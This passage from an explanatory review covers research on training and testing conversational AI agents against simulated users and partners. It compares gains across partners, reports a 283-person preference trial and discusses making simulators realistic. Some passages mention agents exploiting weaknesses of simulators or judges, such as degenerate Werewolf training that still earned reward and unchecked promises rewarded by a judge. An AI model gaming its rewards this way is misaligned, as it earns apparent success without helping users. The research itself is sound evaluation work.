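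Yu and colleagues also tested their agents with five partners. The table gives the goal scores on SOTOPIA-hard, with GPT-4o as judge:

| Partner | Before reinforcement learning | Goal reward only | Goal, relationship and knowledge rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.91 | 6.57 | 7.39 |
| Small model trained to imitate GPT-4o | 6.76 | 7.21 | 7.75 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.88 | 6.80 | 7.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.00 | 5.57 | 6.38 |
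| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.54 | 6.61 | 6.71 |

The agent with all three rewards improved with every partner, but it gained 1.48 points with GPT-4o and only 0.17 with Claude. The gains with Claude and DeepSeek could both be due to chance, since the margin of error estimated earlier is about 0.5 points for 140 episodes per agent.

The agent trained on the goal reward alone improved noticeably only with GPT-4o and the model that imitates GPT-4o. With DeepSeek-V3, it did slightly worse than before. We would expect these results if the reward model had learned what works on GPT-4o. Adding rewards for relationships and knowledge seems to have made the training more general, perhaps because asking questions and staying on good terms help with most partners.

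### The same method with four newer opponents

In *SocialRL*, Wang and colleagues retrained Sotopia-RL on the SOTOPIA-π training scenarios, again starting from Qwen2.5-7B, and tested it with four opponents. These are its goal scores on SOTOPIA-hard, averaged over five repeated runs:

| Agent | Qwen2.5-7B as opponent | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-35B | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-7B | 5.38 | 4.03 | 4.58 | 4.18 |
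| Retrained Sotopia-RL | 6.92 | 4.68 | 4.43 | 4.34 |
| Gain | 1.54 | 0.65 | −0.15 | 0.16 |

The trained agent scores about 2.4 points lower when it moves from a familiar opponent to an unfamiliar one. The untrained agent also scores 1.1 points lower on average with the same change, so nearly half of the trained agent's drop is not due to training.

The gains are a better guide, but they still vary widely between opponents. The average gain with the last three opponents is 0.22 points, a seventh of the gain with Qwen2.5-7B. The gain with Qwen3-8B is clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs, while the results with Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-5.5 are indistinguishable from no gain. This comparison uses only 14 scenarios.

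The large gain came against Qwen2.5-7B, the model that the agent itself started from. It is unclear whether the retrained agent also practised with Qwen2.5-7B. This model may simply be the easiest of the four opponents to persuade.

The other three sets of tasks in the study give a more favourable picture:

| Tasks | Gain with Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-35B | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All SOTOPIA scenarios (points out of 10) | 1.52 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
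| SOTOPIA-π test scenarios (percentage points) | 7.7 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 8.0 |
| AgentSense (percentage points) | 9.8 | 3.6 | −1.3 | 10.7 |

(AgentSense is a separate collection of scenes based on film and television scripts, often with more than two speakers.)

After training, the agent improved with all four opponents on the SOTOPIA-π test scenarios, which resemble the training scenarios, and slightly more with GPT-5.5 than with Qwen2.5-7B. On SOTOPIA-hard, where the tasks were harder and less familiar, little of the improvement remained with the two largest opponents. A test that changes only the partner or only the tasks might not show this drop.

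The same learned behavior can raise relationship scores with one partner and lower them with another. Retrained Sotopia-RL scored higher than the untrained model with Qwen2.5-7B on all four sets of tasks, but lower with the larger Qwen3.5-35B on all four. On SOTOPIA-hard, its relationship score, on a scale from −5 to 5, rose from 1.61 to 1.99 with Qwen2.5-7B and fell from 1.94 to 1.31 with Qwen3.5-35B.

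Long messages are one possible reason for the worse relationships. In Yu and colleagues' version of the agent, the average turn grew from 37 words before reinforcement learning to 77 after it, which they took as a sign of richer conversation. People playing SOTOPIA characters wrote about 17 words per turn. A person might well lose patience with a friend whose replies are always long, but neither study tests whether length is the cause.

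### SocialRL's own agents and the strongest opponent

Wang and colleagues argue that training on single replies is shortsighted, so their method uses complete conversations. The agent talks to an opponent, and after each of the agent's turns a reward model writes two to four pass-or-fail criteria for each of six qualities, such as progress towards the goal and sensitivity to the other person's feelings. The agent's reward for the turn is the weighted share of criteria it passes. The weights favour rapport early on and the goal in the middle. The agent earns a further reward at the end if it has achieved its goal.

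Training helped little without rewards for single turns. Against GPT-5.5 on the SOTOPIA-π test scenarios, a Qwen2.5-7B agent succeeded in 52.5% of conversations before training, 53.2% after training on the final result alone, and 63.3% after training with the full method.

The researchers report an average improvement of about 0.7 points on SOTOPIA-hard across four small models. Sorting their scores by opponent shows where it comes from:

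| Gain for | Qwen2.5-7B as opponent | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-35B | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.96 | 2.03 | 1.45 | 1.36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 1.54 | 0.16 | −0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.12 | −0.37 | 1.11 | 0.06 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.81 | 1.38 | 1.05 | −0.83 |
| Average | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

The average gain was zero with GPT-5.5 as the opponent, and two of the four models did worse than before training. A developer who tested only with the three smaller opponents would have expected an improvement of nearly one point.

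These results do not quite test transfer to new partners. Wang and colleagues write that they trained their agents against the same four opponents, which would make GPT-5.5 a familiar partner. All four models improved with GPT-5.5 on the SOTOPIA-π test scenarios, by between 1 and 23 percentage points, but their improvement with this partner did not carry over to harder tasks.

### Training one model in every role

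In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) extend self-play with a method called OMAR, in which a single Qwen2.5-7B model plays every character in a conversation and learns from all of their results. At the end of each SOTOPIA episode, GPT-5 scores each character on the seven dimensions, and the combined score is the reward for everything that character said.

The researchers had the trained model hold 100 conversations with its untrained self, and a version of GPT-5 again judged them. The trained model scored moderately higher on the dimensions it had trained on and gained more on several it hadn't, especially willingness to compromise. This is only a weak test with a new partner, because the untrained model has the same habits the trained one started with.

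An example from Jiang and colleagues shows how a habit can succeed in a simulated conversation and fail outside it. Alex wants fried chicken for dinner, while Sam is trying to eat healthily. The trained model, playing Alex, offers to go to a salad bar tomorrow if they have fried chicken tonight. The researchers count this as a socially skilled use of commitments, and it may be. But the episode ends that evening, so the judge can reward the promise without checking whether Alex keeps it, whereas a real friend would find out the next day.

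Training can also go wrong in cruder ways. Jiang and colleagues found that the models repeated their instructions, mixed languages and copied other players' lines. The risk was greatest in Werewolf, a game in which hidden werewolves try to avoid being voted out by the villagers. One side always wins, so the winning players earn a reward even if everyone has written nonsense. The researchers had GPT-5 check each turn, gave no reward to turns that failed the check, and stopped training when too many did. They write that training failed easily without such measures.

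All of OMAR's reported tests pair the trained model with other models. Yu and colleagues also leave tests with human partners to future work. Human participants in their study and in SocialRL's only rated transcripts. It is therefore still unknown whether the social skills these agents learned in SOTOPIA would help them talk to a person. The best evidence on transfer to people comes from assistants that help with ordinary requests.

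### One assistant trained with different simulated users

Suh and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, trained copies of the same assistant, a small model called Qwen2.5-3B, with different simulated users and compared them. The training method, the two judges and the scoring instructions were the same for every copy.

In each practice conversation, the simulated user has a goal, such as getting a more concise version of a text, and the assistant has to infer it from the user's messages. Each side gets at most five turns, enough for 91% of the real conversations in the researchers' data. Two judge models then score the assistant from 0 to 10, based on the conversation and a description of the user's goal, and the average of their scores is the reward.

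The main comparison is between four simulated users, all built from the same 14-billion-parameter model:

- a basic role-playing simulator, which writes every message itself
- a role-playing simulator that starts from a real person's first message
- a role-playing simulator that starts from a real first message and also receives a personality, such as being impatient
- a fine-tuned simulator, which has learned from real users' messages to AI systems and also starts from a real first message.

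After training, the researchers paired the assistants with simulated users that they had not met. The table shows the judges' scores, which the researchers multiplied by ten:

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with the basic role-player | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Role-player with a real first message | 63.3 | 82.9 | 87.5 |
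| Role-player with a real first message and a personality | 63.1 | 79.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator, based on later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the basic role-player gained 20 points with that partner and 12 points, three fifths as much, with the fine-tuned simulator. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator gained 20 to 24 points with every partner. With the basic role-player, it matched the assistant that had trained with that partner.

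Suh and colleagues again point to how predictable role-players are. The fine-tuned simulator, by contrast, can be vague or hold back information. An assistant that can handle such a user can probably handle a cooperative one too, but the reverse doesn't follow.

The assistants would have looked equally good if they had been tested only with the basic role-player. According to Suh and colleagues, earlier studies of this kind of training usually tested assistants with the simulator they had trained with, so they could not have revealed the difference.

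### What 283 people preferred

The researchers then recruited 283 people through Prolific. Each was randomly assigned to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement, and chose a topic from a list so they could write about something familiar. They first answered a few questions about what they had in mind, such as who the readers would be.

On each turn, two anonymous assistants answered side by side, in random positions. The participant chose the better answer and explained why, and the conversation continued from that answer for at least five turns. Each participant compared two of three assistants: one untrained, one trained with the basic role-player and one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. At least 90 people compared each pair, making at least 450 choices.

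| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-player vs untrained | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator vs untrained | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator vs trained with role-player | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

The 20-point gain with the role-player therefore brought no detectable benefit with people. A small benefit is still possible, since the interval extends to almost 55%. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator did better, but people chose the untrained assistant's answer over its answer in about two of five comparisons.

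Participants often described the role-player's assistant as thorough and neatly organised, but also stiff and full of bullet points. They found the other assistant more personal and better at using what they had already told it, though its responses were sometimes too long or too literary. Some preferred the untrained assistant for short pieces because it got to the point.

The partner may not be the only cause of the null result. When the fine-tuned simulator replaced the role-player, the judges stayed the same, so the drop in the gain from 20 points to 12 fairly measures how much of it depended on the partner. In the human trial, the partner, the tasks and the judges all changed at once. Some of the remaining 12 points may have come from behavior that the judge models rated highly and people did not. But both trained assistants learned from the same judges, so judge errors alone are less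 likely to explain why people preferred one assistant to the other.

It is also unclear which feature of the fine-tuned simulator made the difference. The basic role-player in the human trial wrote its own first messages, while the fine-tuned simulator began with real ones. Suh and colleagues did separate the two in an automatic test called WildBench, where assistants continue 1,024 real conversations and other models check each reply against a list of requirements:

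| Assistant | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 51.1% |
| Trained with the basic role-player | 53.6% |
| Trained with a role-player and real first messages | 56.6% |
| Trained with a role-player, real first messages and personalities | 57.7% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% |

The two improvements to the role-player closed about half of the gap, mostly because of the real first messages. People never tried the assistants trained with the improved role-players. They might have preferred those to the untrained assistant as well. If so, the trial's result would apply only to the most basic kind of role-playing. WildBench may also slightly favour the fine-tuned simulator, because its conversations come from the same source as the simulator's training data, although the researchers kept the two sets separate.

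### Whether the difference grows during a conversation

Small weaknesses could add up over a conversation. If an assistant misunderstands a follow-up message, the user may correct it in a way that never came up in training, and the assistant may handle that badly too.

Suh and colleagues found some evidence of this. They compared the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the one trained with a role-player and real first messages. The gap between their scores was wider in longer conversations when both talked to the fine-tuned simulator, but stayed about the same when both talked to the role-player.

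This comparison groups conversations by total length rather than following the same conversations from turn to turn. Because the simulated user can stop once its request is met, long conversations may include more requests that are difficult or that the assistant has failed to meet. That could widen the gap even if no weakness builds up over the conversation.

In the human trial, the better assistant's share of choices also tended to rise with each turn, but with about 90 choices per turn for each pair, each share has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The trial may also have hidden part of the effect, because every conversation continued from the preferred answer. A rejected poor reply therefore did not affect later turns, as it would in ordinary use.

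### How far the result is likely to extend

The researchers trained one assistant with each simulator, so differences between the assistants could be due to luck in the reinforcement learning runs. The confidence intervals account for variation between participants but not between training runs. Some further runs make luck a less likely explanation, because every assistant trained with a fine-tuned simulator did better than every assistant trained with a role-playing model. With three different models role-playing a user with a personality, the trained assistants met between 57.5% and 59.2% of the WildBench requirements. With fine-tuned simulators of three sizes, they met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8%, and the largest simulator produced the best assistant.

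The writing tasks may exaggerate how much the choice of simulator usually matters. On WildBench, the two assistants from the human trial differed most in creative writing, by 12.9 percentage points, and did not differ significantly in mathematics or programming. An assistant can often succeed on a programming question by knowing the answer, whatever kind of user it trained with.

All the trained assistants were also very small by the standards of late 2026, and the conversations were in English. A stronger model may already handle vague or impatient users well, so training with an easy simulated user may hurt it less. But it may also be better at exploiting a simulator's weaknesses. The Berkeley study doesn't show which effect matters more.

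### Why another trial found a benefit

An earlier trial with people did find that training with a role-playing simulator helped. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) asked 201 online workers to write documents with the help of anonymous assistants, only some of which had been trained this way. The training raised user satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%.

Suh and colleagues cite CollabLLM and other methods that train assistants against role-players, including *UserRL* (2025), as examples of the usual practice of testing an assistant with the simulated partner it was trained against. CollabLLM is an important exception, however, because it was also tested with people.

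The simulator's instructions can't be the explanation, because Suh and colleagues copied their role-player's prompt from Wu and colleagues, including the advice to start with vague requests, put in little effort and occasionally make mistakes. CollabLLM did use a different model, GPT-4o mini, to play the user, but stronger role-players did not produce significantly better assistants in the Berkeley study.

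The rewards differed much more. CollabLLM scores a reply by what happens after it. For each possible reply, the software simulates several ways in which the next few turns might go, scores each resulting conversation and takes the average:

reward for a reply = average over simulated continuations of (task success − length penalty + interactivity)

For documents, task success is the similarity between the finished text and a real article that the simulated user has in mind. The length penalty grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write, up to 1. A judge model rates interactivity from 0 to 1.

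Two of these three parts don't depend on a judge's taste. An assistant can't easily reach the target article by sounding helpful, and it loses points when the user has to read too much. The Berkeley judges scored reply quality against written criteria, and some participants found the resulting assistant stiff and repetitive. The length penalty might explain much of the time CollabLLM's users saved, because shorter replies are quicker to read, whichever partner the assistant trained with.

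Wu and colleagues also trained on the kind of task they later gave people. They trained their document assistant on 100 articles, whereas the Berkeley assistants were trained on all sorts of requests and then tested on three kinds of writing. CollabLLM also started from a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, which is more than twice the size of the Berkeley assistant.

The difference in what the two trials measured may matter just as much. CollabLLM learns to ask questions, such as what tone the writer wants, which take up a turn but help later. If an assistant in the Berkeley trial asked a good question and the participant chose it, both assistants saw the answer and could use it in their next reply, so the one that had asked gained no lasting advantage. Total time and overall satisfaction do reflect the benefit of a question that prevents two rounds of corrections.

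Asking for missing details may also be a skill that transfers unusually well. The role-player is instructed to leave out details until the assistant asks, and real people leave out details too. An assistant can therefore learn to ask from a partner that is unrealistic in other ways. In the 2023 study by Hong and colleagues, agents that learned from invented conversations to ask about a customer's tastes also did well with people.

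But an assistant may not need training to learn this. Wu and colleagues also tested the original model with added instructions to ask clarifying questions. The table shows the results for documents with the simulated user:

| Assistant | Similarity to the target article | Interactivity | Tokens per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.2 | 46 | 2,490 |
| With instructions to ask questions | 35.0 | 62 | 2,180 |
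| After CollabLLM's training | 36.8 | 92 | 2,000 |

(A token is a word or part of a word. The last row is for the version with the highest interactivity.)

The instructions alone produced about 60% of the improvement in similarity. Training had a larger effect on interactivity, which a judge model scored. Wu and colleagues note that the instructed model sometimes asked unnecessary questions, and training may have taught the assistant when to stop.

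The two trials are therefore compatible. Training an assistant with a role-player can help people when the reward measures something they care about and the role-player is realistic in the way that matters for the task. The Berkeley trial shows that a large gain with a role-player doesn't guarantee any benefit to people, and that training with a simulator closer to real users can work better under the same reward. Researchers could test how much of the difference between the results comes from the reward by training assistants with each study's reward against both kinds of simulator, then having people complete a whole document with each assistant.

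## Making simulated partners more like people, and checking the result

In the Berkeley trial, people preferred the assistant trained with a simulated user that had learned from real messages. Training such a simulated user requires a large collection of human conversations, so many developers instead try to make an ordinary model more realistic by changing its instructions.

### Instructions that models exaggerate

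Many τ-bench tasks already include instructions about mood and manner, like the one that describes Mei Davis as sad, in debt and very brief. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that models follow such instructions very differently. When the instructions described a customer as "extremely distraught", Llama 3 70B wrote stage directions about sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o just wrote that it was really upset. GPT-5 mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters with instructions about mood and manner, and 514 without them. The researchers call this *directive amplification*.

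They then removed these instructions from the tasks and kept only the facts. The agent's average success rate across six simulated customers rose from 61.4% to 68.4% in the shop, but barely changed at the airline. Amplification probably doesn't fully explain the rise, because the largest increase, from 60.5% to 77.2%, came with GPT-4o as the customer, and GPT-4o had hardly exaggerated. The language model that rewrote the tasks may also have made them clearer.

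More detailed instructions do not necessarily help. In the 451-person study, Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on how their participants had behaved. It told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. They tried it on 50 tasks:

| Measure | People | Standard prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with a polite expression | 11% | 44% | 28% |
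| Share of the customer's words in the first two turns | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Turns that express uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Turns that contain a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Turns that express emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Turns that propose a different approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| User-Sim Index (overall likeness to people) | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The simulated customer became less polite and revealed less at the start, as intended. But it expressed uncertainty twice as often as people do and emotion only half as often, even though the prompt asked for frustration.

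About 3.9 of the 6.3 points lost on the index came from the score for reactions to errors. That score depends on rare behaviours, so small changes can move it a lot. The effect on success rates is more worrying, because the average gap between the agent's success with the simulator and with people grew from 18 to 29 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues point out that such a small trial can't show that prompting never works.

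### Copying the habits of particular people

RealUserSim tries to prevent exaggeration by showing the model how strong each habit should be. Zhu and colleagues took longer English conversations by 7,311 people from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o write up to 15 instructions about each person's style, with examples from that person's messages, and ended up with 7,275 profiles. One instruction is to use "hmm" or "ahh" to show hesitation, and its examples include "hmm i think the older people".

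To test the profiles, they had GPT-4o play 504 of these people in new versions of 600 real conversations. GPT-4o also compared each new conversation with the original and judged whether the two matched on each of five aspects. The profiles raised the match rate from 24.2% to 45.3%.

Most of the matches without a profile were in technical knowledge, which matched 93% of the time with or without one. With a profile, the average match rate for the other four aspects (personality, writing style, information sharing and pacing) rose from about 7% to 33%. Writing style was still the hardest to copy, at 26%.

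These figures may be too high. The researchers removed any example from the conversation they were testing, but they kept the instructions. In 530 of the 600 cases, GPT-4o had written those instructions partly or entirely from that same conversation. A fairer test would build each profile only from the person's other conversations, but about two thirds of the people had just one conversation.

On τ-bench, the researchers gave each simulated customer the profile of a random WildChat user. The agent's success rate fell by a little over 3 percentage points on average. They call this a realistic stress test, but no people did these tasks for comparison, and some of the failures are weak evidence about real customers. In one task, the customer is instructed to insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling. With a hesitant person's profile, the simulated customer broke these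 instructions by agreeing to cancel at the first suggestion.

In another, more believable failure, a simulated customer with a terse profile asked the agent to cancel the reservations "as listed" without saying which two, and the agent cancelled four.

The profiles also cover some groups poorly. Only 38 belong to people aged 55 or over, the age group in which *Lost in Simulation* found the largest difference between speakers of two dialects. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) describes a method for creating simulated users who are not in the original collection. The method converts conversations into a learned numerical representation, draws new points from it, and turns those points into instructions.

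### Training a model to write the user's side

Assistant models are trained to give complete, well-organised answers, so a prompt asking one to act like a user has to work against that training. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model called UserLM to write the user's side of a conversation. They started with versions of Llama 3 that had not been trained as assistants and trained them on about 344,000 WildChat conversations.

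For each conversation, GPT-4o first wrote a short summary of what the user wanted. The researchers included the summary to make UserLM easier to direct towards a task, but kept it vague because a model given all the details would just repeat them. A conversation with three user messages gave four training examples. In the first three, UserLM saw the summary and everything said so far, and learned to produce the user's next message. In the fourth, it saw the whole conversation and learned to produce a marker that ends it.

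No person's conversations appeared in both the training set and the test set, so UserLM could not do well just by learning one person's habits. The larger version, UserLM-8B, did better than GPT-4o in several tests of realistic behaviour. In one, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant doesn't know the answer and asks the user for it. A person who needed help would not supply it. UserLM-8B stayed in the user's role 94% of the time, compared with 39% for GPT-4o. An AI-text detector gave UserLM-8B's opening messages an average 80% chance of being human, compared with 3% for GPT-4o's and 90% for those from real users.

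The choice of simulator greatly affected how capable an assistant appeared. As the assistant, GPT-4o solved 74.6% of a set of maths and programming tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but only 57.4% when UserLM-8B did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic. They may be right, but they did not run the same tasks with human users.

Some of the drop may come from flaws in UserLM-8B. It passed on about 76% of the information in the task, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and an assistant can't solve a maths problem if the user leaves out a number. It also added its own demands, such as not using certain built-in functions, much more often (44% compared with 1%). Real users also leave out information and add demands, but the lower score is a more accurate measure of how the assistant would do with them only if they do so about as often as UserLM-8B.

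### Why UserLM does badly on τ-bench

Although UserLM-8B learned from real users, it scored 62.0 on the User-Sim Index, below most ordinary models. This low score is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' observation that all four fine-tuned simulators had trouble following instructions. A τ-bench customer has to give the right order numbers, accept some offers and refuse others, but UserLM-8B was trained with brief summaries that left out such details.

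It also sometimes confused the roles and opened a conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. This is compatible with its 94% in the earlier test, which began with an ordinary question to an assistant, much like a WildChat conversation. Long instructions about a customer-service call are much less like its training data.

For the same reason, its score on τ-bench does not show that training on human messages is a bad approach. The simulated user that produced the preferred assistant in the Berkeley trial learned in much the same way, and people used that assistant for writing tasks like those in WildChat. A company that wants to simulate its own customers would probably do better with recordings of its own calls. Zhou and colleagues needed the conversations from their 451 participants for testing, so they did not fine-tune a simulator on them.

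### Training on what people mean

A model can also copy a person's style and still get their opinion wrong. In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model trained to imitate the comments of someone who often uses emojis. Its comment on a news story about wildfires used the emojis but missed the main points of the person's real comment, which expressed sympathy for the victims and criticised the government.

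HumanLM therefore learns to predict a commenter's belief, goal, value, stance, emotion and manner of communication before it writes a comment. The researchers chose these six aspects. In each training step, the model makes several guesses about one of them, such as "disagrees with the policy". A judge model compares the guesses with the real comment and scores them from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning then makes the higher-scoring guesses more likely. The model also writes full comments, which the judge scores for how well they match the main points of the real one.

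In one test, 111 people each wrote a reply to a Reddit post and then rated three simulated replies for similarity to their own. They rated HumanLM's reply most similar 41.4% of the time, compared with 30.6% and 27.9% for the other two models. The improvement is modest, since choosing at random would give 33.3%.

There is less evidence that the method helps in conversations. HumanLM scored 16.3% higher than the best alternatives on average across six kinds of text, but only 4.3% higher on chats with AI assistants. Its User-Sim Index on τ-bench was 46.9, the lowest of the four specialised models. Zhou and colleagues tested a version trained to predict Reddit users' opinions on topics such as family disputes, which is poor preparation for playing a customer who wants to return a water bottle.

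### Making the agent earn information

Another repair deals with simulated users who reveal too much too soon. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) gives the simulated user a list of hidden facts and fixed rules for revealing them. If the agent's question matches a fact exactly, the user reveals that fact and nothing else. Otherwise, the user gives a short reply with no clues. For example, a simulated user planning a dinner might have hidden facts about the occasion, the budget and an allergy. A question about the occasion reveals only the occasion, so the agent learns about the allergy only if it asks about allergies.

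Under these rules, the same question always gets the same kind of answer, which makes comparisons between agents fairer. But real people often mention an allergy without being asked. An agent trained with a simulated user that follows these rules might learn to ask long lists of narrow questions, which a real person would find tiresome.

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*, raise a similar objection, that an agent may score well just by asking many questions. Their simulated user confides in an AI companion only if the companion responds well. It has three layers of information: simple facts, feelings, and deep vulnerabilities. To reach the feelings, the companion must show that it has understood something the user said, without judging it or rushing to give advice. To reach the deepest layer, it must keep this up over several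 exchanges and also respond well when the user shares a feeling. If it lectures the user, it loses some of the user's trust.

The researchers could not use real conversations to teach a model this pattern, because raters judged the companion's behaviour good in only 2.28% of those available. Instead, they wrote artificial conversations in which the user stays the same and only the companion's behaviour changes. The rules come mainly from psychological theories about how trust develops, not from watching people open up to AI companions.

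To test how much the rules matter, the researchers removed the notes on when each fact may be revealed from the training data. This changed the ranking of 12 companion systems more than rerunning the original test did, but had no detectable effect on their scores. When they instead prompted GPT-5.1 to play the user, the ranking hardly changed but every score went up. An error in a simulator's ranking may therefore not show up in its score levels, and vice versa.

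The finished simulator's ranking of companions correlated at 0.993 with the ranking published in *CompanionBench* (2026). CompanionBench made its ranking with the same kind of simulated user, so the correlation shows that the simulator gives consistent results, but not that people would rank the companions in the same order.

### Testing the reaction to bad service

A developer usually has records of how people reacted to an old agent and wants to predict how they would react to a new one. The simulated shopper in the first section fits the old records perfectly but is useless for this prediction, because it buys half the time regardless of what the agent recommends. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that would detect this problem.

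In one study, 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with an AI assistant. About 80% of the shopping tasks were randomly assigned to a helpful assistant and 20% to a deliberately poor one, which misread keywords, focused on trivial details and used a weakened search. Participants did not know there were two assistants. After each conversation, they reviewed it and reported how they had felt at every turn. Average frustration was 0.06 with the helpful assistant and 0.16 with the poor one, while average satisfaction was 0.38 and 0.23. Because the assignment was random, any differences beyond chance must have been caused by the assistant.

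The researchers then built simulated shoppers using only the conversations with the helpful assistant, and had them talk to the poor one. A good simulator should change in the same way as people did, although it has no examples of bad service to copy. They compared three:

- a model with instructions that included leaving if it became too annoyed
- a model that also received the three most similar real conversations at each turn
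- a model fine-tuned on the real conversations.

Both models that used real conversations showed more frustration, asked for more clarification and accepted fewer recommendations. In a shorter account of the study, also called *ConvApparel*, Meshi and Goldman (2026) write that the model given only instructions mostly stayed polite and patient.

A language model rated the frustration in these simulated conversations, and its ratings matched participants' reports only weakly (a correlation of about 0.17). Human observers did no better, at 0.12. The test can therefore show whether a simulated shopper sounds as frustrated as a real one, but not much about the frustration people keep to themselves. Participants also knew they were using an experimental system that might perform poorly, so they may have been more patient than ordinary shoppers.

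Even the better simulators were easy to distinguish from real people. A classifier trained on real and simulated conversations told the two apart with 99% accuracy, and one that used only single words and word pairs reached 92%. The simulators may still be adequate stand-ins, because a difference in wording matters only if the assistant or the judge responds to it.

The study covers only one kind of bad service. It also did not train an assistant with these simulators, and Meshi and Goldman say it is still unclear how much realism such training needs.

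### A checking procedure

Together, these studies suggest a way to check a simulator before relying on it. Developers can set aside some human conversations, ideally split by person as with UserLM, and not use them to build or adjust the simulator. They can then compare simulated users with the people in those conversations. Comparing two groups of people with each other shows how large a difference to expect by chance. Including a poor agent, as ConvApparel did, also helps because a simulator can match people's behaviour with a good agent but not react to a bad one.

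The measures used for this comparison also need to be tested. In *On Evaluating User Simulators*, Zhou and colleagues planted ten faults in a simulator, and measures adapted from the 451-person study missed all of them. Three other existing sets of measures caught five or six each, but all three missed a simulated user that was too lenient with one favoured agent. Stopping conversations too early even made the simulator look more realistic on some of the researchers' own measures, because the normal version talked for longer than real users did. Developers can find out which faults a good score rules out by planting a few likely ones and checking whether the measures detect them.

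The next step is to test the agent with several simulators, including at least one that it didn't train with. If an improvement disappears with a different simulator, it is unlikely to hold with people. Suh and colleagues recommend this as a cheap early test, although the assistant they trained with a role-player kept more than half of its gain with a new simulator and people still did not prefer it. Simulators can share faults, so an improvement that holds across several of them is weaker evidence than an improvement with people.

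Finally, people should do a smaller set of the tasks, with easy and hard ones from every area the agent will handle. Zhou and colleagues recommend this in the 451-person study, along with reporting whether the ranking of agents and the main conclusions still hold. Developers should look at easy and hard tasks separately because errors can cancel out in an average, as they did in *Lost in Simulation*. They should choose the tasks using old simulated results, then run new simulations to compare with people, so that chance results in the first runs don't distort the comparison.

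Suppose training raises an agent's simulated success rate by 10 points on both easy and hard tasks, but its success rate with people rises by 9 points on easy tasks and 1 point on hard ones. The simulator predicted the gain on easy tasks fairly well, so the developer should examine how the simulated users behave on hard tasks. Like an audit of the judge, this comparison applies only to the version of the agent that people tested. A simulation card, the standard form described earlier, would be a good place to record the result.

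### How many people the check needs

In the Berkeley trial, people chose the better assistant's answers about 58% of the time. Suppose that a developer wants to detect a true preference of 58%, compared with the 50% expected if two assistants are equally good. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of independent choices needed is:

n = [1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.84 × √(0.58 × 0.42)]² / (0.58 − 0.50)² ≈ 304

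The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. If each participant makes five choices, 61 people might seem to be enough.

But five choices by one person are not independent. Someone who dislikes bullet points may reject the same assistant five times, and the developer learns little more after the first rejection. In the Berkeley trial, each participant's choices also came from a single conversation about a single document.

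Let ρ be the correlation between choices by the same person, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they are always the same. With m choices per person, the required number of choices grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. For m = 5:

| Correlation (ρ) | Increase in choices needed | People needed | Chance of detecting 58% with 90 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 1 | 61 | 93% |
| 0.2 | × 1.8 | 110 | 72% |
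| 0.5 | × 3 | 183 | 50% |
| 1 | × 5 | 304 | 33% |

The last column uses 90 people because the Berkeley trial had at least that many for each pair of assistants. A developer can estimate ρ from a small pilot. If ρ is high, recruiting more people helps much more than asking each person for more choices. The analysis also has to treat each person's choices as a group, for example by resampling whole participants when calculating the margin of error.

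Smaller effects need far more data. Detecting a 54% preference takes about four times as many choices as detecting 58%.

Side-by-side choices are also unusually efficient. If separate groups of people talk to each agent instead, the developer needs about 610 independent conversations per agent to detect the difference between success rates of 50% and 58%. At SimulatorArena's cost of $5 to $6.50 per human conversation, that would cost between $6,000 and $8,000.
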